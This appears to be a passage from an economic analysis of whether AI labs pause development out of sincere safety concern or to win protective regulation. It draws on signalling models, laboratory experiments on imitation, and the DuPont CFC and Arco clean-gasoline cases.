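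When δ is high, there is also a stable outcome in which no firm signals. The government assumes that any firm that goes clean early is a mimic, so it never responds, and Alder has no reason to signal. Since no firm goes clean early, nothing contradicts the government's assumption. Denicolò considers this outcome less reasonable than the one with partial mimicry, and says that standard tests for implausible beliefs would rule it out.

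### From hidden costs to hidden motives

The firm in Denicolò's model hides its costs and seeks only profit, whether those costs are low or high. When an AI lab pauses, outsiders often want to know its motives.

Much of the arithmetic still carries over. The value a sincere lab puts on safety gives it an extra reason to pause, which takes the place of the single-crossing condition. In the earlier example, where licensing was worth 200, a strategic lab gained 40 from a pause that cost 20 when the government's reaction was 0.3. A government that understood this would react less. If its reaction fell to 0.1, a strategic lab would only break even and might pause some of the time. A sincere lab that valued safety at 20 would come out 20 ahead and would always pause.

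The comparison is weaker on the government's side, because the government in Denicolò's model wants to regulate only if the signal is genuine. The danger from AI may justify licensing even if the lab that paused is cynical, so the government's Bayesian update about the lab's sincerity matters only to the extent that sincerity affects the case for licensing. It might, if a sincere lab pauses only when it has seen something dangerous, while a strategic lab pauses whenever lawmakers are paying attention.

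In Denicolò's model, a government can go on dismissing every signal, because neither kind of Alder wants to go clean for its own sake. Dismissing every pause is much harder when some labs are sincere. If the government and the public did so, q would be zero, and a strategic lab would have nothing to gain from a pause and would never make one. But a sincere lab would still accept a pause that cost 15. Any lab that paused would then have to be sincere, so it would no longer make sense to dismiss the pause. This holds at least when pauses are cheap enough for a sincere lab to make without any reward.

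Denicolò (2000), in *A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance*, an earlier version of the paper, also covers a government that would regulate even without a signal. If δ is high, there are two stable outcomes, and the government adopts the rule in both. In one, Alder does nothing. In the other, Alder goes clean because, if it stayed dirty, the government would conclude that the technology was expensive and drop the rule. Alder is then paying to protect a rule the government already intended to adopt. Denicolò warns that this outcome may be an artefact of assuming that the government can't regulate in the first period. Still, a lab that has called for strict rules may fear that racing ahead would weaken its case. It could then pause to avoid losing a planned law, even though the pause doesn't make the law any more likely than it was at the outset. Denicolò also notes that nothing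 in the model depends on pollution, so it would suit any rule that burdens some firms more than others, such as a safety standard.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals directly with hidden intentions, though between states. One state is about to develop AI powerful enough to overpower another, and only it knows whether it would use that power to violate the other's sovereignty. It can send a costly signal beforehand to show that it wouldn't. The paper compares four kinds of cost: one the state bears only if it breaks its word (tying its hands), one it bears at the start (a sunk cost), one it bears in instalments, and one it may later recover (a reducible cost). A lab's pause looks like a sunk cost when it begins, but turns out to be a reducible one if licensing follows.

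### Restraint to raise barriers and restraint to prevent a law

*Frontrunners and Laggards* (Urpelainen, 2011) presents a model similar to Denicolò's entry example and also assumes a benevolent regulator with limited information. Companies in this model take voluntary action "to induce regulation that raises barriers to entry". Urpelainen finds that society doesn't always lose by this, because the regulator gets a more accurate estimate of compliance costs and a credible commitment from the companies to keep producing.

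Urpelainen's model also offers a reason why compliance often costs less than officials forecast. If companies comply only when it is cheap for them, the costs officials later observe come from the firms best suited to the rule. Regulators who judged the burden of a new AI standard by how easily one well-prepared lab had met it voluntarily would probably underestimate its cost to everyone else.

A profit-seeking firm might also restrain itself for the opposite reason, to stop a law from passing. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, model an industry that pollutes, a campaign group that wants less pollution, and a regulator. The group must spend money to get a bill proposed, and the bill may fail. If the industry cleans up enough beforehand, the bill would add too little to justify the group's spending, and the campaign never starts. The industry gains nothing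 from cleaning up by less than that, because it would pay for the cleanup and still face the bill.

In their model, a cut in pollution of size z costs the industry z² and is worth z to the campaigners. The regulator gives both equal weight, so it would propose a cut of 0.5, which would cost the industry 0.25. The table uses their formulas with a campaign cost of 0.05.

| Chance that the bill passes | Voluntary cut that prevents the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
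|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, as a campaign isn't worthwhile |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Cuts by 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.141 | 0.100 | Nothing, and takes its chances |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Cuts by 0.44 |

A stronger threat of regulation can therefore produce either more restraint or less. When a bill is unlikely to pass, the industry can prevent a campaign for it with little restraint. When the bill is almost certain to pass, the industry does nearly as much as the law would require. It can do slightly less because the campaigners avoid the cost of a campaign. In between, prevention is expensive and the industry would rather risk the bill passing. Lyon and Maxwell also find that uncertainty about the campaigners' costs can make an industry do more. They offer this as a reason why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gases while the Bush administration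 opposed mandatory limits.

A cynical lab could pause for the same purpose. The product qR covers this case if q and R are both negative. Suppose that a strict law would cost a lab 50, and that a voluntary pause would cut the chance of the law from 60 percent to 40 percent. Then q is −0.2, R is −50, and the pause is worth 10. This weakens the earlier claim that a small lab can prove its good faith cheaply because licensing would hurt it. It could be pausing to make the law look unnecessary. This would be more plausible if several small labs paused together, since one small lab's pause is unlikely to reassure anybody.

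A firm's attitude to the law helps to distinguish the two motives. According to Denicolò, a firm trying to prevent a law would prefer that it never pass, whereas a firm signalling that it can comply cheaply may welcome the law and lobby for it, as he believes DuPont and Arco did. So a lab that pauses and asks for binding rules is probably not trying to prevent them. But it may want a mild law to avoid a severe one, and a sincere lab would ask for binding rules too. Denicolò also cautions that the passage of a tougher law does not rule out an attempt to prevent it, because the attempt may have failed or may have led to a weaker law than would otherwise have passed.

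### When AI developers gain from rules that exclude nobody

In Denicolò's and Urpelainen's models, firms want rules that hurt their competitors. Recent game-theoretic models suggest that AI developers might want rules even if those rules hurt no competitor.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that work on the same product in turn. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it, for example for medical screening, and can make it safer. Safety costs money, but customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue.

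Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. In one of the paper's examples, a unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. If a rule requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25.

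The companies couldn't have reached this result with a promise alone. The generalist moves first, and once it had done its share, the specialist would make more money by doing less than it had agreed. A rule that binds both solves this problem, so Laufer and colleagues call it a commitment device. They conclude that rational developers might prefer regulation "and even seek it out".

This gives a strategic lab another reason to want rules. The rent R as defined here doesn't include it, because no competitor loses anything, but the lab would still count it. Suppose the lab's expected rent is 12 and binding commitments would be worth another 50 to it. If a pause raises the chance of the law by 0.2, the lab's expected gain is 12 + 0.2 × 50 = 22, and a pause would have to cost more than that to show sincerity. But the law in this model is good for everyone involved, and the government has no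 hidden costs to discover. Developers who wanted the law could just ask for it, so it isn't clear why they would need to pause.

In the equal-split example, if a rule requires safety of 0.49 and binds only the specialist, the generalist leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist earns almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than with no rule. A general-purpose lab might therefore lobby for regulation that binds its customers.

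Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring in a model that adds competition between several specialist firms and bargaining over the fees they pay for the AI model. Moderate rules can raise the industry's total profit, because the AI provider invests too little in safety when the other firms capture part of the benefit. Strict rules cut profits and may drive the provider out of the market. A rule that binds the provider alone can't raise its profit, because it could already have chosen that level of safety, so it has little reason to ask for one. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as bad advice and toxic output, but not catastrophes.

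*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that race for a commercial prize and share the risk that one of them causes a disaster, which would wipe out all their stakes. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximised the labs' own combined payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Several inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and others are Gan's assumptions, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

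Labs that cared only about their own payoffs would therefore do better under a speed limit that bound them all. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match it. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but has no penalties or speed limit. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

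In Gan's calculations, total risk also rises with the number of labs. A licensing system that admitted only a few labs would then reduce the danger and raise their profits. If that is right, a lab seeking a rent and a lab seeking safety could both sincerely recommend the same law, and its contents would reveal very little about a lab's motive. Gan's model also includes a way to slow the race without creating such a rent. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

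*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models firms that can commit themselves to safety. Developers can work safely or skip precautions and work faster. If skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below 33 percent, careless firms win and society benefits from their speed. Above 78 percent, firms choose safety on their own. Between those levels, each firm is tempted to be careless, although all would do better if everyone were careful.

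Punishing all careless work helps when the risk is moderate but does harm when it is low, and a regulator may not know how high the risk is. Han and colleagues model pairs of developers who can agree to work safely and accept a penalty for breaking the agreement. Developers who don't sign remain free to take risks. This leads to better outcomes than blanket punishment and doesn't require anyone to measure the risk. The agreement doesn't give the signatories a licence or protect them from competitors.

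### Slowing down with no law in prospect

A profit-seeking lab might pause even without hoping for regulation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

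Whether the firms race or slow down depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm's profits are twice as sensitive to its own progress as to its rival's. If a summary measure of the danger is below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, slowing to the speed of safety research is stable and racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At 0.9, if the rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down first. If the firm expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, it does better to slow down and let the rival catch up.

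A leading lab could therefore stop alone and let a competitor catch up purely out of self-interest. This makes a pause weaker evidence of a lab's motives. In the earlier example, a sincere lab would give up 20 for the safety that a pause provides. If 15 of that is the value of protecting its own future profits, a strategic lab would give up 15 too. With an expected rent of 12, a pause would then separate the two kinds of lab only if it cost between 27 and 32, instead of between 12 and 32. The more dangerous AI is to the labs themselves, the narrower this range is likely to be.

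Fudenberg and Koh also consider delays in detection, which bear on how outsiders should judge a pause. Labs build models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice for some time that a lab has sped up again. In the middle range of danger, joint restraint holds only if this delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm could build a large lead in secret, and each firm would expect the other to try.

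## Laboratory experiments on costly signals and imitation

The models so far assume that firms and governments work out each other's best replies. Experimenters have tested how far people do this by paying them to play signalling games, but few of these games involve a firm that gives up profit to influence a law. Schmid (2015), in *Voluntary industry standards*, studied the kind of restraint that Lyon and Maxwell modelled, in which firms raise their own standards so that consumers stop lobbying for stricter ones. Schmid calls this a Greek gift because it may leave consumers worse off. Earlier experiments had shown that people punish other players for reducing their earnings. Schmid tested whether they also punish a player who only weakens their reason to lobby. If the public does resent a tactical pause, a strategic lab has to count the backlash as part of C.

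A cynical pause may also fail to prevent regulation. Stanford GSB (2019) describes research by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz on firms that go beyond the law to reduce support for regulation. In their experiments, environmentalists eased their push for regulation when nearly all the companies in an industry joined a voluntary scheme, but usually not when only some did. The number of companies that joined mattered much more than how deep the reforms went. A lab that pauses alone is therefore unlikely to head off a law, whereas a shallow joint slowdown might.

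### How often weak firms imitate strong ones

The most detailed evidence on imitation comes from a game that the economists David Cooper and John Kagel have run in several versions. In Cooper and Kagel (2001), *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, one player is an incumbent firm. A computer assigns it high costs, which make it weak, or low costs, which make it strong, with equal probability. The incumbent chooses an output from 1 to 7. The second player, a potential rival, sees the output but not the costs, and decides whether to enter the market. Entry is profitable against a weak incumbent but not a strong one, so a weak incumbent may want to produce more than it otherwise would to look strong.

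The table gives the incumbent's earnings for the outputs that matter most.

| Output | Weak, rival enters | Weak, rival stays out | Strong, rival enters | Strong, rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 168 | 444 | 276 | 568 |
| 4 | 132 | 408 | 352 | 628 |
| 5 | 56 | 182 | 334 | 610 |
| 6 | −188 | −38 | 316 | 592 |

An incumbent that ignored the rival would choose 2 if weak and 4 if strong. A weak incumbent that copies the strong one's choice of 4 loses 36, whatever the rival does, and keeping the rival out is worth 276. Imitation therefore pays if it lowers the chance of entry by more than 13 percentage points. This is the condition qR > C, with R = 276 and C = 36.

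Cooper and Kagel ran the game with two kinds of rival. Reluctant rivals do better by entering only if there is at least a 78 percent chance that the incumbent is weak, while eager rivals do better by entering if that chance is above 17 percent. The starting odds are even, so an eager rival will enter unless the incumbent's output persuades it not to. It is in the same position as the pessimistic government in Denicolò's model.

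Some groups played with abstract labels such as "A players" and "B players", and others read about existing firms and other firms. The table shows how often weak incumbents produced 3 or more.

| Games | Reluctant rivals, abstract labels | Reluctant rivals, business labels | Eager rivals, abstract labels | Eager rivals, business labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 29% | 47% | 28% | 40% |
| 13–24 | 47% | 52% | 50% | 51% |
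| 25–36 | 57% | 60% | 54% | 53% |

Imitation was profitable from the start. In the first 12 games with abstract labels, reluctant rivals entered against 55 percent of the incumbents that produced 1 or 2 and 16 percent of those that produced 3 or 4. This 39-point gap was three times what a weak incumbent needed to profit from imitating, yet fewer than a third of them did. Business labels sped up learning but made little difference by the end.

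A later experiment, *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (Cooper and Kagel, 2004), helps explain the slow start. Pairs of players made joint decisions by instant message, and the researchers read the messages. At first, many pairs picked the output with the highest earnings without considering what the rival would infer from it. They learned to play strategically by putting themselves in the rival's place. Against reluctant rivals, weak pairs imitated at a rate 12.5 percentage points higher than individuals in the first 12 games, and about 5 points higher once they had experience. AI labs also make decisions in groups, and they employ people whose job is to anticipate how officials will react, so they would probably learn faster than students do.

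Even so, many people pass up a profitable deception. In *Do Liars Believe?*, Sheremeta and Shields (2012) found that 40 percent of senders in a game with free messages did not adopt deceptive strategies. This fits Farrell and Rabin's remark that people lie less than game theory predicts.

### Whether rivals discounted the signal

Eager rivals should have been hard to fool, because if weak and strong incumbents all produced 4, the rivals would learn nothing and enter. In the simplest equilibrium, strong firms produce 6, which weak firms can't profitably copy, so none imitate. In a semi-separating equilibrium that Cooper and Kagel describe, strong firms produce 5, one weak firm in five copies them, and rivals enter 11 percent of the time when they see a 5.

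By the last 12 games of the experiment, more than half of the weak incumbents were imitating, mostly by producing 4. Eager rivals who saw an output of 3 or 4 stayed out between a third and a half of the time. In the first 12 games, 26 percent of the incumbents that produced 3 or 4 were weak under abstract labels and 32 percent under business labels, well above the 17 percent at which entry becomes profitable. By the last 12 games the share was probably around 40 percent, and rivals still stayed out 42 percent of the time under abstract labels and 32 percent under business labels.

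Imitation remained profitable because rivals became only slightly more suspicious as it spread. In the last 12 games with abstract labels, an output of 3 or 4 lowered the chance of entry by 35 percentage points compared with an output of 1 or 2. A weak firm that produced 4 gained about 97 from the lower chance of entry and gave up 36. In Denicolò's model, mimicry is limited because the government stops responding once there are too many mimics. Imitation in the experiment went well past the equivalent limit and stayed there for the rest of the session.

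Rivals also doubted signals that they had good reason to believe. An output of 5 earns a weak firm at most 182, barely more than the 168 it is guaranteed at output 2, and an output of 6 always loses it money. Yet eager rivals entered against roughly 40 percent of the firms that produced 5 or more. If officials, like these rivals, give cheap signals too much credit and expensive ones too little, a short pause will persuade them more than it should, and a long pause less.

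These mistakes cost little. A rival that stayed out after seeing a 3 or 4 in the early games gave up 27 to 47 units on average, or 3 to 5 cents.

### How strong firms learn to stand out

Strong incumbents eventually respond to imitation by sending a more expensive signal. In *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997) describe the usual sequence. Each type of firm first chooses the output that would suit it if nobody were watching. Weak firms then try to imitate strong ones, and strong firms separate from them only if imitation has made the original signal useless. When rivals were eager to enter, about 30 percent of strong incumbents were choosing an output of 5 or more by the end of a first session. With players who had experience of the game, the share reached 85 percent, and nearly all of them chose 6.

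Reluctant rivals stayed away from firms producing an output of 4, even when many of those firms were weak. Strong firms therefore had no need to stand out, and experienced players almost never tried to. By analogy, a sincere lab that already has the government's support has little reason to make a pause expensive enough to be convincing.

Separation also depends on whether the receiver can see that a mimic would be worse off. Cooper and Kagel raised a weak firm's payoff for an output of 6 from a loss to a gain of 38 if the rival entered and 162 if it didn't. Weak firms still had no reason to choose 6, since choosing 2 guaranteed them 168. But rivals found this harder to work out, and strong firms tried to stand out less than half as often. Among returning players under abstract labels, no strong firms chose 6 in the final games, compared with 83 percent in the original version. Cooper, Garvin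 and Kagel (1997), in *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, likewise found that separation came faster when other players could easily see that a weak firm would never choose the signal.

This is discouraging for a sincere lab. The players could see the weak firm's earnings and still had trouble. Outsiders judging a pause would have to estimate qR themselves, so even a pause that costs more than qR may convince few of them.

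Groups also did better at this. With eager rivals and experienced players, strong pairs soon settled on an output of 6. Rivals then entered every time they saw a 4, and nearly all the weak pairs went back to producing 2. Individuals with the same amount of practice still entered rarely enough to make imitation worthwhile. Cooper and Kagel also had players practise against reluctant rivals, where imitation works, before switching them to eager ones. Individuals adapted more slowly than complete beginners, while pairs adapted faster. An organisation used to easily convinced audiences may therefore be quick to change its signal when the audience becomes more sceptical.

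### Past signals and the tests that theorists use

Denicolò set aside the equilibrium in which no firm signals, partly because standard tests for implausible beliefs rule it out. These tests assume that receivers who see an unexpected action ask which type could possibly gain from it, but players in laboratory experiments often don't.

Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, changed the payoffs in simple signalling games without changing the set of equilibria. The changes still affected how players adjusted, and with some payoffs players often ended up in the equilibrium that the refinement tests reject. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* studies a case closer to a pause, where firms could burn money to show investors that they were valuable. One of these tests often predicted behaviour badly when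 an equilibrium other than the one it selected left everyone better off. Investors based their bids mainly on what firms had signalled in the past.

So the outcome Denicolò considered unreasonable may be a real possibility. If the first few labs to pause turn out to have done it for the licensing profits, officials may dismiss later pauses, including sincere ones. Later mimics will find it easier to seem sincere if the first few labs keep their word after a law passes.

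### Costly promises and trust

In the games about incumbents, the hidden fact is a firm's costs. Other experiments concern intentions, which is closer to the question of whether a lab is sincere. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) found that people placed more trust in promises that took more effort to send, but the senders of those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't believe that these promises were more reliable, although they had acted as if they were. A pause might likewise lead outsiders to trust a lab more than they could justify if asked.

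Feicht, Grimm and Seebauer (2013), in *An Experimental Study of Corporate Social Responsibility through Charitable Giving*, set up markets in which sellers of identical goods competed on price and could offer to give part of their profits to charity. Sellers used these offers whether or not the offers were credible, so buyers were right to be wary of them.

*Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, by Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, compared free and costly messages between players, some of whom wanted to cooperate. Cooperative players were more likely to trust a costly message when they received one, but players sent costly messages less often, and the cooperative ones earned less overall than they did with free messages. Free messages worked reasonably well because some players kept their promises even when they would have earned more by breaking them. If some labs are like that, a government that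 listens only to labs willing to lose large sums could miss useful warnings from sincere ones.

Research on diplomacy adds to the doubt about receivers. Governments almost always send costly signals alongside others, so Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, isolated their effect in an experiment and found gaps between senders and receivers. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes recent evidence on whether costly signals work as mixed, and notes that policymakers who send them rarely justify them by the money they have sunk.

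### How far the results carry over to AI labs

The stakes in these games were tiny. In the 2001 experiment, imitation cost a weak firm less than 4 cents a game and could win it 28 cents. Players earned $17.50 on average for a session of just under two hours. *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999) reports a game between firms and planners in China, played for higher stakes in some sessions, with both students and managers who had dealt with such planners in their work. Making the payments five times larger led to more strategic play early on, but players still moved towards a pooling equilibrium only gradually and never completely. Wording that referred openly to planners and managers also made the managers play more strategically. On this evidence, a real company with billions at stake would probably start imitating sooner than the students did.

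But officials would learn more slowly than the student rivals. Cooper and Kagel's players played up to 36 games, and after each one they saw every incumbent's output and true costs, and the rival's response. They also swapped roles every six games, so everyone who judged a signal had recently had to decide whether to fake one. An official may see two or three pauses in a career and never find out for certain whether any of them was sincere.

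The incumbents' types also differed only financially. Strong firms produced more because it was cheaper for them, and no player had an equivalent of V, the value a sincere lab puts on safety. These experiments are therefore better evidence about labs that pause to show they can comply cheaply than about labs that pause to show their motives.

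## What protective rules have been worth to incumbents in other industries

Companies have sometimes asked for rules that hurt their competitors, and a few gave something up beforehand. Two of them came close to a strategic pause. The chemical company DuPont promised to stop making the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer, and backed international limits while it was working on substitutes. Arco, a Los Angeles oil company, sold cleaner gasoline early and then supported strict state rules that its own trade association opposed. Both firms probably profited from the rules, but neither gave up much to get them or stopped developing its main products.

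### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap chemicals of low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. DuPont sold them under the name Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont fought regulation but promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

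CFCs were becoming a poor business by then. Johnson Wax, which made household products, gave up CFC sprays in 1975 and other brands followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US then banned most CFC aerosols. This left producers with too many plants, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. The ones it found were too toxic or too expensive, and customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were legal. DuPont stopped the research in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration had little interest in new limits and scientists had lowered their estimates of the damage to the ozone layer. After that, the substitutes had little commercial future unless governments restricted CFCs.

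In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. Two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence in June 1986 and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. That September DuPont supported international limits, though it still maintained that current emissions posed "no immediate danger" (DuPont 1986). A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

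DuPont changed its position again in March 1988. Early that month its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs altogether. A scientific panel then reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. DuPont announced a complete phase-out within a week of the report and, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, three weeks after the refusal. In June 1990 governments amended the treaty to end CFC production by 2000.

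The economic attraction for DuPont was that the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. If a producer sold only 40 percent as much by weight, at five times the price, its revenue would double. Substitutes cost more to make, so profits wouldn't rise in proportion. But making them took complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which only a few large companies could manage. Maxwell and Briscoe expected small producers, especially in developing countries, to be the main losers. Two days after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that appliance makers were counting on DuPont for a new refrigerant.

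DuPont gave up little. It went on selling CFCs, and its promise covered production that the treaty was already due to halve and that many in the industry expected to end anyway. An executive at ICI, its British rival, called the announcement anything but a major change. DuPont raised its spending on substitutes to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner, but that was an investment in products it hoped to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product worldwide. DuPont's CFC sales were probably one or two percent of its total sales of about $30 billion a year. DuPont was closing a small, ageing business, whereas an AI lab that pauses stops work on the product it expects to depend on for its income.

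### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe disagree and argue that the company had understood the commercial advantages since 1986, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up a change already under way. One vice-president urged colleagues to move first so that DuPont would get most of the public credit.

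In Regulation (2003), Thomas Lyon, who co-developed the Lyon and Maxwell model, interprets the case much as Denicolò does, as a signal that compliance would be cheap. He adds that DuPont gained most from the stricter treaty because it had a substantial lead in developing substitutes.

A third explanation is that DuPont wanted a mild rule to prevent a strict one. In 1986 one of its managers and the head of the industry's lobbying group both believed that strict American regulation was coming unless companies acted. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to switch, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted 10. The treaty gave DuPont a slower timetable than an American law might have, and it bound European competitors too. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, stresses that the company campaigned against effective controls even after the treaty.

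Lyon says that DuPont held its CFC patents only until the late 1940s. That doesn't fit a popular account in which the company supported the ban because those patents were about to run out.

The profit explanation depends on DuPont having had a lead in substitutes when it made its decision, and there is some evidence that it did. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading replacement, in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. European producers also suspected in 1986 that DuPont had changed its position because of a technical breakthrough.

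But DuPont's lead in CFC substitutes was uncertain. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2021) compared the substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua concludes that the treaty triggered almost all the science and innovation on substitutes, contrary to the common belief that they were ready beforehand. Falkner reports that by 1989 DuPont expected to start commercial production of one substitute, HFC-134a, only several months before ICI.

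So in 1986 DuPont had some old laboratory work, a strong research department and a reasonable hope of winning a race that hadn't really started. It was making an inexpensive gamble on R, the regulatory rent. Either a strategic company or one worried about ozone could have done the same.

The timing in 1988 gives some support to DuPont's account. The commercial case for leaving the CFC business changed little in the three weeks between Heckert's refusal to the senators and DuPont's reversal, but the science did change. The panel's findings also made stricter rules much more likely, though, and DuPont knew it. Either motive would explain the reversal, so it doesn't show which one mattered more.

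DuPont gained less from the restrictions on CFCs than it had hoped. The EPA had seen that restricting supply would raise CFC producers' profits. It considered charging fees, auctioning production rights or requiring recycling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Congress later imposed a windfall profits tax. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont was counting on, because they damage ozone too, though less than CFCs. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

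DuPont sometimes opposed stricter rules. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phase-out to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. By October 1991 it had adopted 1996 as its own target for phasing out CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

### Arco and California's gasoline

Arco paid somewhat more for its early move than DuPont did. In August 1989 it announced EC-1, a cleaner gasoline for older cars that it had spent $20 million developing. EC-1 replaced leaded regular at the same price to dealers. The same day, state officials were approving a 20-year clean-air plan that called for much wider use of methanol, an alternative fuel that could have taken sales from gasoline. The Los Angeles Times' *Head Start for Arco* (1989) noted that the company made no secret of the timing.

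In September 1990 Arco introduced EC-Premium, which cost 4 cents a gallon more to make than the gasoline it replaced but sold at the same price. Its chairman, Lodwrick Cook, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Arco Delivers Its 2nd Punch in Cleaner-Burning Gas War* that the company wanted to convince regulators and legislators that reformulated gasoline was the most efficient way to clean up the air. He also hoped to recover the extra cost through higher sales.

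Arco sold about 18,000 barrels of premium a day in southern California, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *ARCO Selling Second Reformulated Gasoline* (1990). At 42 gallons a barrel, giving up 4 cents a gallon comes to about $30,000 a day, or $11 million a year. If nothing changed before the new state rules took effect in 1996, the total would be about $60 million, or $80 million with the cost of developing EC-1. Arco's profit in 1990 alone was over $1 billion.

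Arco's next fuel would have been a much larger sacrifice, and the company declined to make it alone. In July 1991 it announced EC-X, which it said would cut smog-forming emissions by about a third. EC-X would cost 16 cents a gallon more than ordinary gasoline, and Arco would have to spend about $1 billion refitting a refinery to make it. Arco demonstrated that the fuel worked, but the Los Angeles Times' *Arco Ties 'Clean' Gasoline to New State Standards* (1991) reported that the company would sell it only if the state made every refiner do the same, because competitors selling dirtier gasoline would otherwise undercut it. Premium made up about 18 percent of Arco's gasoline sales, which implies total sales of about 100,000 barrels a day. An extra 16 cents a gallon on all of it would have cost about $245 million a year, more than 20 times what the company was giving up on EC-Premium.

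Arco asked the California Air Resources Board, which writes the state's fuel rules, to base the new standard on Arco's formula. In November 1991 the board approved rules close to what Arco wanted, to take effect in 1996. The Western States Petroleum Association, the industry's trade group, estimated that the rules would cost refiners $6 billion to $10 billion. Arco, the state's largest gasoline seller, was the only oil company to endorse them, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Hits California Reformulation Move* (1991).

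The details of the rules mattered because each refinery is different. The Los Angeles Times' *Arco to Unveil Its Cleanest Gasoline Yet* (1991) reported that each company's costs would depend on whose formula won, and that Arco's would presumably require the fewest changes to its own plants. Another refiner, Unocal, later cited evidence of Arco's influence in a filing defending itself against the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. The filing, published by the FTC (2004), noted that EC-X met every limit in the final rules except the one on oxygen. It also cited testimony from the board's executive officer that the agency would have faced criticism if the public had known that staff modelled the rules on Arco's fuel. Unocal had an interest in presenting Arco as the winner, but the similarity between the formula and the rules isn't in doubt, since an Arco executive had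 called the draft rules "very close" to EC-X at the public hearing.

Arco may have had less cynical motives. No company could sell a more expensive fuel for long if drivers could buy a cheaper one across the street, so even a refiner that cared about smog would have needed a rule. Arco also offered its formula to competitors for free, which reduced any advantage it had. And it may have cared more about keeping methanol out than about hurting other refiners, in which case it wanted one set of rules partly to prevent another.

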